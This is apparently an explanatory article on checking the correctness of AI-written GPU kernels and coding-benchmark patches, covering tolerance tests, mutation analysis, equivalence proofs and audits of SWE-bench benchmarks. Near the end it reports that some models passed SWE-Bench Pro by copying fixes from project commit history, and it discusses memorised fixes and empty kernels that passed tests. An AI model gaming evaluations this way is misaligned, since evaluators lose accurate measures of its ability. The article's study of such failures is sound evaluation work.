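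Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error allowance for each output number, using a version of the reference program that records where rounding occurs. If u is the largest relative error of one rounding, the classical worst-case error for a sum of n terms is roughly n × u times the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the rounding errors average out to zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with √n. For a million terms in 32-bit arithmetic, this reduces the allowance from about 6% of that sum to 0.006% times a safety factor. On one GPU, numoracle caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it rejected none of 33,960 correct runs. The errors may not average out on structured inputs, such as an array of identical numbers, so the tool also has a mode that uses worst-case bounds.

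### Audits of kernels that had passed

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues estimated that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They took three generated kernels for each single-operation task and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for possible flaws and write a test for each flaw. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the kernels that Lange and colleagues had generated. These tests could catch kernels that fail on data shapes or memory layouts that KernelBench's own tests don't cover.

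Those failures may not all be false acceptances, because a kernel that works only for the shape given in the task may still meet the specification. An auditor can also easily misjudge a kernel, as the published example shows. Zhu and colleagues say that this kernel reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads than numbers to add, but in the code they print, every thread first stores its partial sum, which is zero if it had nothing to add.

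A larger audit raises the same issue about the domain. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examined 2,638 kernels that another system had already accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, such as giving identical output on repeated runs. Most of the failing kernels returned an ordinary number where the reference returned "not a number" or an infinity. Without the check for that mismatch, the failure rate is 8.7%. Counting the checks with tolerances as well, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check. The usual test with a few random inputs accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter one rejected, and the reverse happened 14 times.

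Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement must handle infinities as the original does. This requirement is reasonable for software that people will use, but the task may not have included it. The valid shortcut of returning 1/n for the mean of a softmax would also fail a check for this requirement.

Li and colleagues separated these cases more carefully. Of their 838 kernels, 548 passed five random draws, and 136 of those (25%) later failed on some finite 32-bit input. Another 362 failed only in 16-bit formats, nearly always because they would not run, and their publishers had not promised support for those formats. Even the 25% figure depends on the assumption that a kernel should handle every finite input. Comparing outputs can also miss faults in code that never runs. One submission contained custom GPU code that its main function never called, so all 24 successful tests had compared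 PyTorch with PyTorch. When Li and colleagues activated the custom code, it returned an output of the wrong shape.

### Planting faults to measure a checker

Audits cannot show what share of faults a checker misses, because nobody knows how many faults the kernels contain. Mutation analysis, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, avoids this problem by deliberately adding faults. A researcher makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these mutants the checker rejects.

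Some changes to a program don't affect its result. If the summing loop starts at 0 instead of 1, it adds an extra zero and the sum is still correct, so it would be wrong to count this as a fault the checker missed. Du and colleagues therefore counted a changed program, or mutant, only if they could find a witness, meaning an input on which the mutant fails the benchmark's comparison and the unchanged program passes.

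A September 2026 study applied 124 code-changing rules to GPU programs that correctly solved 188 KernelBench tasks, producing 10,303 mutants. Removing those that did not compile, duplicated another or were clearly equivalent to the original left 8,253. For 7,384 of these, the study found a witness, an input that shows the mutant is not equivalent to the original. KernelBench's five inputs, with both tolerances at 0.01, missed 1,248 of the 7,384, or 16.9%. If the other 869 mutants were real faults too, the rate would be 25.7%.

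The misses depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants with a witness | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | + replaced by − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Wrong choice between tied values | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Leftover elements skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
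| Precision | Running total kept in 16 bits | 271 | 78.6% |

Boundary faults often survive because the benchmark's array sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for a partial block never runs. On the benchmark's inputs, most precision faults produce errors smaller than the tolerance. But a witness can be an input that the task cannot generate, so a mutant without relu counts as faulty even where the task supplies only positive numbers. The 16.9% is therefore not the share of invalid submissions that KernelBench accepts, and models may make these mistakes in different proportions from the mutants.

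Li and colleagues' November study used a smaller set of mutants and found a similar minimum miss rate. They made 1,646 mutants from 90 previously accepted kernels, but 571 were unusable, mostly because the unchanged kernel itself failed a control test. Five random draws of inputs caught 539 of the rest. A longer search exposed another 77, so the five draws had missed at least 77 of 616 faulty mutants, or 12.5%. Nine more mutants were equivalent to the original under the test setup, and 450 remained unresolved. If all 450 were faulty, the miss rate would be 49%, so the true rate could lie anywhere between 12.5% and 49%. Of the 77 mutants exposed by the longer search, 69 needed inputs with a special structure, and only five were caught by more random draws.

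Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a more varied checker on nine kernels with faults planted by hand and 15 correct ones, and it judged all 24 correctly. Li and colleagues later ran eleven checking strategies on ten planted faults from the same project. Every strategy caught all ten, including the one that used five ordinary random inputs, so such a small set cannot show which checker is better.

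The larger sets can also help in designing better tests. Du and colleagues selected inputs that together exposed as many mutants as possible. Two such inputs per task caught 98.0% of mutants, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. When they chose the inputs using half the mutants and tested them on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8%. A typical pair was one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. They also found that the stricter protocol in *KernelBench-Verified* caught 8.5 percentage points more mutants than the official test, with 4.5 points due to the tighter tolerance and 4.0 to the four new input distributions.

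If the inputs are too harsh, however, correct kernels can fail too. When Du and colleagues multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300 in a sum of 4,096 terms, rounding errors alone made a correct kernel fail. Their reconstruction of Sarkar's random-input method rejected correct kernels 107 times. Two KernelBench tasks are so sensitive to rounding that the 32-bit reference fails the benchmark's comparison with its 64-bit version, so the comparison is not a fair test of any 32-bit solution to them.

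### Exact tests followed by a proof

Tolerances would be unnecessary if tests demanded exact equality and a proof dealt with the differences due to rounding. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. It runs the candidate repeatedly on the same input while delaying selected memory operations. If the result depends on which thread finishes first, the delays may change it, and the system rejects any kernel whose output differs by even one bit.
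2. An AI agent rewrites both the candidate and the reference as simpler programs with as little parallel work as possible. Each simplified program must match its original bit for bit on every tested input.
3. Agents translate the simplified programs into Kuiper, a language for writing GPU programs with machine-checked proofs, and test for exact equality again. They then prove that both translations meet one specification over the real numbers, which they derive from the reference alone.

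Addition of real numbers gives the same result in any order, so the proof counts a kernel that only rearranges a sum as equivalent, however much accuracy the rearrangement loses. The two sums with 10⁸ at the start of this section therefore count as equal, although one program returns 0 and the other returns 1.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried the system on kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. All the kernels had passed the benchmark's tests. Fifteen matched the reference bit for bit and needed no proof. They took 14 others through all three steps, and 11 ended in a proof. Two of the remaining three used instructions that Kuiper did not support. The third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but is a different function over the real numbers.

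Two more kernels, meant to compute ELU and hardtanh, were empty. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and hardtanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues say the kernels passed because of the tolerance, but the inputs could also explain it. If the submissions returned their input, they would be exactly right for every number between 0 and 1, and no tightening of the tolerance would catch them.

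To test the first step, the team planted synchronisation faults in programs, producing 143 mutants that ran. The system caught 92 of them. Of the 51 it missed, three had the fault in code that never ran, and 28 never produced a different final output. The other 20 had conflicts within a group of 32 threads that run together, where the tool cannot insert a useful delay. The same step also found four previously unreported problems, including two clear bugs, in three very large kernels from existing projects.

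The first step took about a minute and a half for a typical KernelBench kernel, but the whole process took 143 minutes and used 5.7 million tokens of model input. The proof applies only to the translated programs, and only tests check that these match the original kernels. If a candidate fails only on an untested input, the agent's simplified version may not contain the fault, and the proof could then succeed even though the candidate is wrong.

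## Proving that two programs compute the same function

A proof of equivalence covers every input, whereas tests cover only a sample. But no algorithm can produce either a proof or a counterexample for every pair of programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program P ever halts. For any P, one can write a second program that takes a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always finishes, and it returns 0 for every n if and only if P never halts. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether P halts by comparing the second program with one that always returns 0, which contradicts Turing's result.

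A checker could in principle try every input of a fixed size, but a kernel that reads a thousand 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Practical tools therefore accept only certain kinds of program or return "unknown" when they can't decide, and many do both. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits are less of a problem for GPU kernels than one might expect, because fast kernels tend to follow regular patterns that make them easier to analyse.

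### Running programs on variables

The usual starting point is symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables in place of numbers. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) illustrates it with two short programs. One computes t = x + y and returns t × t, while the other returns x × x + 2 × x × y + y × y. Each instruction builds an expression instead of a number, so the programs return (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y². A computer algebra system then expands the difference between them, and the terms cancel to zero. The programs therefore agree for all real x and y, whereas random tests could only show that a disagreement is very unlikely.

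The same procedure can confirm some of the shortcuts that models found in KernelBench. For the mean of a softmax over three numbers, let D = exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃). Symbolic execution of the original program gives

(exp(x₁)/D + exp(x₂)/D + exp(x₃)/D) / 3 = D/(3D) = 1/3,

which proves the shortcut correct for all real inputs, though not for infinities.

Someone still has to decide which inputs a proof must cover. A checker can prove that a kernel that always returns zero matches relu(x − 2) only if the user restricts x, for example to values between 0 and 1.

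### Two ways to compute softmax

Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, compares GPU kernels in this way. Their main example is softmax, for which the ordinary program computes

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/S, where S = exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃)

for four inputs. FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step in language models, uses a version that can process the inputs one piece at a time. It keeps the largest number so far, m, and a running total, d. When a new number v arrives, it computes m′ = max(m, v), replaces d with d × exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′), and then replaces m with m′. At the end, each output is exp(xᵢ − m)/d.

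Let M₁ = max(x₀, x₁), M₂ = max(M₁, x₂) and M₃ = max(M₂, x₃). Symbolic execution of the FlashAttention version gives yᵢ = exp(xᵢ − M₃)/T, where

T = ((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) × exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) × exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃).

This looks very different from the ordinary formula, but the intermediate maxima cancel. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the part of T that comes from x₀ is

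exp(x₀ − M₁) × exp(M₁ − M₂) × exp(M₂ − M₃) = exp(x₀ − M₃).

The other parts simplify the same way, which leaves T = exp(−M₃) × S. The numerator is exp(−M₃) × exp(xᵢ), so exp(−M₃) cancels and each output equals exp(xᵢ)/S.

Over the real numbers, this argument holds for any values of M₁, M₂ and M₃, not just the maxima, because they cancel. The choice of maxima matters in floating-point arithmetic, where large exponentials overflow. In the 32-bit format, exp(x) becomes infinity once x exceeds about 88.7. Given the inputs (100, 100, 100, 100), the ordinary program divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number" for all four outputs, while the FlashAttention version correctly returns 0.25 for each. With smaller inputs, both programs give sensible results, but the last digits can differ because the programs round at different points.

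A program can therefore be equal to softmax over the reals and still have a serious fault. A version that subtracted the running minimum would also be equal over the reals, but on the inputs (0, 100) it would compute exp(100), which overflows in single precision.

Volta also needs to tell reliably whether a complicated expression is zero. It first multiplies out the fractions, which usually leaves a sum of terms such as p(x) × exp(h(x)), where p and h are polynomials. Driscoll and colleagues proved that, after terms with the same exponent are combined and constants moved out of the exponents, such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With one variable, dividing a sum that is zero everywhere by its fastest-growing exponential leaves that exponential's polynomial plus terms that shrink towards zero as x increases. The polynomial must therefore also tend to zero, which only the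 zero polynomial does. Removing this term and repeating the argument shows that the other polynomials are zero too. The theorem doesn't extend to a softmax of a softmax, which puts one exponential inside another.

### Every order in which threads can run

A GPU kernel runs many threads in an order set by the hardware, and a proof has to hold for every possible order. In the ordinary softmax kernel, each thread stores one exponential in memory shared with the other threads in its block, waits at a barrier until they have all done the same, and then adds up the stored numbers. Without the barrier, thread 0 might read a number before thread 1 had written it, which is called a data race.

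Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier or finishes, then runs the next, and records which shared memory locations each thread reads and writes. If two threads use the same location, at least one of them writes to it, and no barrier fixes their order, Volta reports a race. It also reports a deadlock if the threads wait for each other forever. When it finds neither, a theorem guarantees that every other order would produce the same expressions, so checking one order is enough. Driscoll and colleagues verified the key step of this theorem with Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

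The theorem applies only to kernels whose structure doesn't depend on the data. Volta must be able to determine the number of threads, the array sizes, every memory address and the direction of every branch without using the input values. Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention usually meet these conditions, but sorting does not, because the input values determine which elements to swap. Volta also doesn't support square roots or changes that move work from one block of threads to another.

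Within these limits, Driscoll and colleagues proved that several FlashAttention kernels match a plain attention program. They did the same for a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds to run about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Volta also checked seven versions of a summing program from an NVIDIA tutorial and rejected three for data races. Those three rely on threads in a group of 32 running in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

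Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way. It could therefore miss a fault in the last, partly filled block. KernelBench's tests missed many faults planted there.

### Solvers that search for a counterexample

Many tools compare ordinary processor code using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays and looks for values that make it true. To compare programs f and g, a tool uses the solver to search for an input x with f(x) ≠ g(x). Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent. The solver may also run out of time or return "unknown".

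These solvers can represent an integer as 32 bits, which reproduces overflow exactly. If a tool compares the formula n(n+1)/2 with its repaired version for n ≥ 1, the solver could return n = 46,341, the smallest value at which the original overflows.

Loops are harder because the number of repetitions can vary with the input. One option is to write out the loop a limited number of times, but the proof then covers only inputs that need no more repetitions than that. Alive2, which checks optimisations in the LLVM compiler, works within such a bound. Another option is to find a relationship that holds after every pass. In the summing loop, the total after pass i is i(i+1)/2. The next pass adds i + 1, which gives (i+1)(i+2)/2, so the relationship still holds. In ordinary arithmetic, this proves that the loop matches the formula for every n ≥ 0.

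General-purpose solvers often handle exponentials poorly. Driscoll and colleagues ran Z3, a widely used SMT solver, on the equivalence check for one output of each of three FlashAttention kernels. Z3 returned "unknown" after three seconds for each kernel. When they added the rule exp(x) × exp(y) = exp(x + y), Z3 ran for more than five minutes and still returned "unknown". Volta's procedure took about 6.4 seconds.

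Z3 does better with simpler formulas. Dirigo, the tool presented in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026), simplifies them by checking one output position at a time. It compares the two programs at that position for all inputs, whereas a test compares every output number for a single input. Fixing the position turns the addresses and thread numbers into constants, which eliminates much of the formula.

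One fault found with a solver shows why this method can work better than testing. A KernelBench task adds up 64 numbers in each column and then applies GELU, which returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs. One AI-written kernel adds only half of the numbers. In tests, both sums are nearly always so negative that GELU returns almost zero for both. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the checker's tolerance of 0.01. A solver can use larger inputs, for which GELU no longer hides the error.

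Dirigo examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests and reported 600 as faulty. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races. For the other 226, Dirigo found inputs on which the kernel's output was wrong and confirmed each one by running the real programs. It found 218 of these 226 faults at the first output position it tried, so checking a few positions finds most of the faults that Dirigo can find.

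Checking a few positions does not prove a kernel correct. Biberstein and colleagues found no fault in another 3,341 kernels after checking at least five positions in each, but report fully verifying only 1,646. Dirigo timed out on 1,175 kernels and did not support 1,872. The solver could also choose any real numbers as inputs, so some of the 226 kernels counted as faulty may be correct on every input their task can generate.

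### Bugs in production kernels

Vu and Tan's RACER, from October 2026, applies symbolic execution to kernels already in use. It returns "equivalent", "unknown", or "inequivalent", the last with an input on which the two programs' outputs differ.

RACER returns "inequivalent" for a kernel with a known bug in vLLM, a program for running language models. The kernel was supposed to combine neighbouring numbers, so that with four numbers its first output would be c₀x₀ − s₀x₁. Instead, it paired numbers from the two halves of the list and computed c₀x₀ − s₀x₂. The outputs differ by s₀(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 when s₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. RACER returns these values along with its verdict.

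When the algebra system can't determine whether the difference between two outputs is zero, RACER substitutes specific values and calculates the difference exactly, or within guaranteed bounds for functions such as exponentials. A nonzero result proves that the kernels differ. If the result is zero, they might still differ at other values, so RACER passes the problem to Z3. RACER returns "equivalent" only if it has proved every output equal.

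Several other techniques make this practical for real kernels:

- Many outputs follow the same formula with different variables, so RACER proves one case and reuses the proof after checking that the variables match up. For one kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 outputs in 71 seconds, while proving every output separately exceeded the limit of 600 seconds.
- RACER runs all the threads from one synchronisation point to the next and looks for conflicting memory accesses, as Volta does. Unlike Volta, it covers all blocks and can follow a calculation through several kernels in a row.
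- Compilers often turn a function such as a logarithm into a long series of instructions. RACER recognises some of these and replaces them with the original function.

Vu and Tan use the bugs they found to explain four blind spots of differential testing. One is that tests rarely hit special values. For example, the hardshrink function should return 0 for any input from −0.5 to 0.5 inclusive, but the version in the attorch library returns 0.5 for an input of exactly 0.5.

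A kernel may also depend on something the tester never varies. In the library Triton-distributed, a summing kernel adds its result to a memory location without first setting that location to zero. If the location already holds c, the kernel returns the sum plus c. Tests may miss this because fresh memory often contains zeros.

Tests usually compare only the declared output, so they miss damage elsewhere. A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library writes 4,096 numbers even when the output has room for only 64. The first 64 are correct, and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

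Finally, a wrong formula can stay within the tolerance. A kernel in FlagGems, another library, is meant to recover a variance v from a stored value r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since 1/r² = v + ε, the kernel should subtract ε, but it adds ε and gets v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the error is 0.002%, which is normally within a test's tolerance for rounding. Comparing the formulas algebraically requires no tolerance and reveals the 2ε difference.

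Vu and Tan checked 2,408 production kernels and found 82 bugs across 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and developers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of those. RACER found 76 of the 82 automatically. Vu and Tan found the other six by manually inspecting kernels with an "unknown" verdict.

The researchers estimate that an ideal differential tester could detect 47 of the 82 bugs. This tester would try every possible input, with a correct reference and the settings that trigger each bug. They reached the figure by judging each bug, without running any tests. A better-designed test could catch some of the other 35. For example, a tester that filled unused memory with random numbers would catch the bug in Triton-distributed.

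Volta detected 9 of the 82 bugs. In 41 cases it stopped at an instruction it did not support, so the gap partly reflects how much of the GPU's instruction set each tool covers. The comparison also favours RACER because it includes only bugs that RACER had helped to find, so it can't show how many RACER missed.

RACER proved equivalence for 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels (70.5%) in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the others it tried. It could not run 499 kernels, for reasons such as memory addresses that depend on the data.

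### What a proof leaves open

Volta, Dirigo and RACER treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so their proofs do not bound rounding error. Driscoll and colleagues chose this model because a strict floating-point checker would probably reject many well-optimised kernels, which routinely add numbers in a different order. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) instead describes a method for reasoning directly about floating-point values.

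The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic can be large even for simple programs. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, tried a textbook matrix multiplication on a KernelBench task that multiplies a matrix by a vector. Its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, and it failed the test. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects rounding error, the largest difference fell to about 0.03. Both kernels compute the same function over the reals, so the same proof of correctness applies to both.

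Martínez and Sorensen also had AI agents write solutions to all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in Kuiper, the language with machine-checked proofs that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues used. Every solution has a proof and passes the benchmark's tests. For 14 tasks, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it guarantees only that the kernel approximates the right formula, with no bound on the error, so numerical tests are still useful.

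Most of these proofs also apply only to particular array sizes. RACER may prove a kernel correct in one configuration and refute it in another. Lange and colleagues published a row-scaling kernel that works in blocks of 128 columns, and it could be proved correct for 256 columns but still be wrong for 130. Kuiper can avoid this problem because a single proof can cover a family of sizes and memory layouts.

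A proof, like a test, depends on the reference being correct. Some of RACER's references came from a language model, and in other cases the researchers compared a kernel with itself under different settings. A written specification can replace the reference, but it may be too weak. Martínez and Sorensen therefore had a person review each solution, and also scanned for commands that make the verifier accept a step without proof.

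Verifying a program may also prove less than equivalence. *ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to annotate GPU code so that a verifier can check it. According to Martínez and Sorensen, *ProofWright* established memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of KernelBench's single-operation kernels, but equivalence for only 14%. *LARK* (2026) notes that its equivalence proofs work only for kernels that process each element separately and produce one output per thread.

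Lastly, a program may rely on unwritten conditions, as AlphaDev's shortened sorting step relied on B ≤ C. The textbook matrix multiplication assumes that its inputs are already in GPU memory, stored row by row without gaps, and that the number of entries in the result is a multiple of 1,024. It launches one block of 1,024 threads for every 1,024 entries and rounds down. For a 100 × 100 result, it launches nine blocks, which compute 9,216 of the 10,000 entries and leave 784 untouched. A proof for a 1,024 × 1,024 result would be valid but would not reveal the missing entries.

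Some of these conditions concern the hardware. While checking AI-written kernels, Driscoll and colleagues found code in which 64 threads read from an array of only 48 numbers. On the three GPU generations they tried, the extra reads returned zeros and caused no error, so every test passed. Volta rejected the code because nothing guarantees that future GPUs will do the same.

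## Software repair tests that fit only one solution

Software repair benchmarks usually specify a task with a bug report in ordinary language, whereas a kernel benchmark has a reference program that defines the correct output for every input. Many different code changes could satisfy the bug report, but the benchmark checks them with tests that a developer wrote for one of those changes.

### From bug report to benchmark task

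The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy. Each task is based on a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accepted. The pull request fixed a reported issue and added or changed tests. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests.

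OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two kinds of hidden test used to judge the patch, which must pass all of them. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Tests that fit only one solution can distinguish the old code from the human fix, but they may misjudge a different patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collected correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks and used them to evaluate tests written by AI models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the best configuration's tests distinguished the old code from the human fix on 59% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of tasks. Developers' tests may do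 better, but *SWEPatchTest* can't measure that because it uses those tests to decide which patches are correct.

One early SWE-bench task shows how unfair a developer's test can be. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its "copy" argument, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires a warning that the argument is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the model can't access.

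In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, and three developers reviewed each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. A serious complaint from one reviewer was enough to exclude a task. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to compare their models.

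### OpenAI's audit of the unsolved problems

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

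The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5% (49 problems), the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required particular details of the implementation.
- In 18.8% (26 problems), the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked behaviour the task never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% (7 problems) had other flaws.

One problem with a narrow test is pylint-4551, which concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The issue is that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code that give the kind of value a variable holds, and the requested change is to show those types in the diagram. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and a hidden test file imports that function by name. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an error before running any test in the file. A patch that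 draws correct diagrams but names the function differently therefore fails.

The tests for sympy-18199 check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses x = 0 when p divides a. For example, 17 × 17 is divisible by 17, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 in its results, but it doesn't. An extra check for this case would fix the bug.

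However, the pull request fixed two other issues and extended the function to composite values of p, which take much more work to handle. For example, x² = 1 has at most two solutions modulo a prime, but it has four modulo 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

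### How common the flaw is

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate among the 138 audited problems can't be extended to all 500, because OpenAI chose those 138 for o3's frequent failures, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. The tests for the other 362 accept at least the patches that o3 wrote, since it solved those problems consistently. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that a sample selected for failure can show how tests go wrong, but not how often they do so across the benchmark.

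The 362 are not necessarily all sound either, because a model can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the developer. For example, a test might require a list in a particular order that most programmers would use anyway.

An earlier estimate had the same difficulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Extrapolating to the other unsolved problems gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark, or 10% if problems that only one or two systems had solved were invalid at the same rate. OpenAI's 82 problems are already more than 10% of the benchmark.

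*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* used two judge models to assess all 500 problems, rather than selecting problems that models had failed. The judges agreed that 117 of them (23%) had tests that could reject a reasonable correct fix. They flagged 85% of the problems that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved, so a rate from the hard problems can't be applied to the easy ones. On problems that earlier evidence had classified, the judges caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. But those were relatively clear cases, and the judges may do worse on the rest.

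To check the flags, the study had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, though some may still be wrong because loosening a test can also let faulty patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

By contrast, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. Maintainers had reviewed 31 patches for these issues, all of which had failed the tests. With so few issues, the true rate could be close to 20%. The review also doesn't directly measure how often tests are unfair, since a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults that would make a maintainer refuse it.

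### Fixes that models remember

Models can sometimes pass unfair tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django gained an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1, so it added one. A programmer who didn't know this could solve the same problem with a differently named parameter but would fail the tests.

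Memorised fixes help most on the problems where independent solutions fail. A model that works out its own fix can pass a narrow test only by guessing the developer's choice, while a model that has seen the fix in its training data can reproduce it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, though lucky guesses may explain some of the 31.

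OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the human fix, and 15 turns to draw information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced a new rule for valid usernames when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 might have given away the answers in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

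Recalling a fix doesn't guarantee a working patch. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix for django-11451, which makes Django stop a login attempt if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 recalled the same condition but put it in a different place. The human fix looks for the username under other names, such as "email", before checking whether it is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it could lock people out of sites where they log in with an email address.

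### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro's task descriptions list requirements and interfaces, which should prevent problems like the one with `get_annotation`. A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against the switch. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many tests that hardly checked the requested behaviour.

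One task in that audit requires a wrong answer. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the hidden test passes only if it returns false, because the developers' original code had a bug that they fixed later.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. An automated filter examined all 731 tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents then investigated each of these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, labelling 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and labelled 249 (34.1% of the 731) as broken. OpenAI summarised the share of broken tasks as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

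Unlike the February figure, these percentages describe the whole public benchmark, because the filter covered every task. They are probably too low if the filter missed flawed tasks, since nobody reviewed the other 445 in depth. They also combine flaws that can reject valid solutions with tests that accept incomplete ones. The engineers found tests that accept incomplete solutions in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The other flaws counted were overly strict tests and missing requirements (OpenAI's new names for narrow and wide tests) and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading task in which the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test expects two.

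Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses and remembered fixes could each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder, some models also copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June for that reason.

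### Passing patches that behave differently

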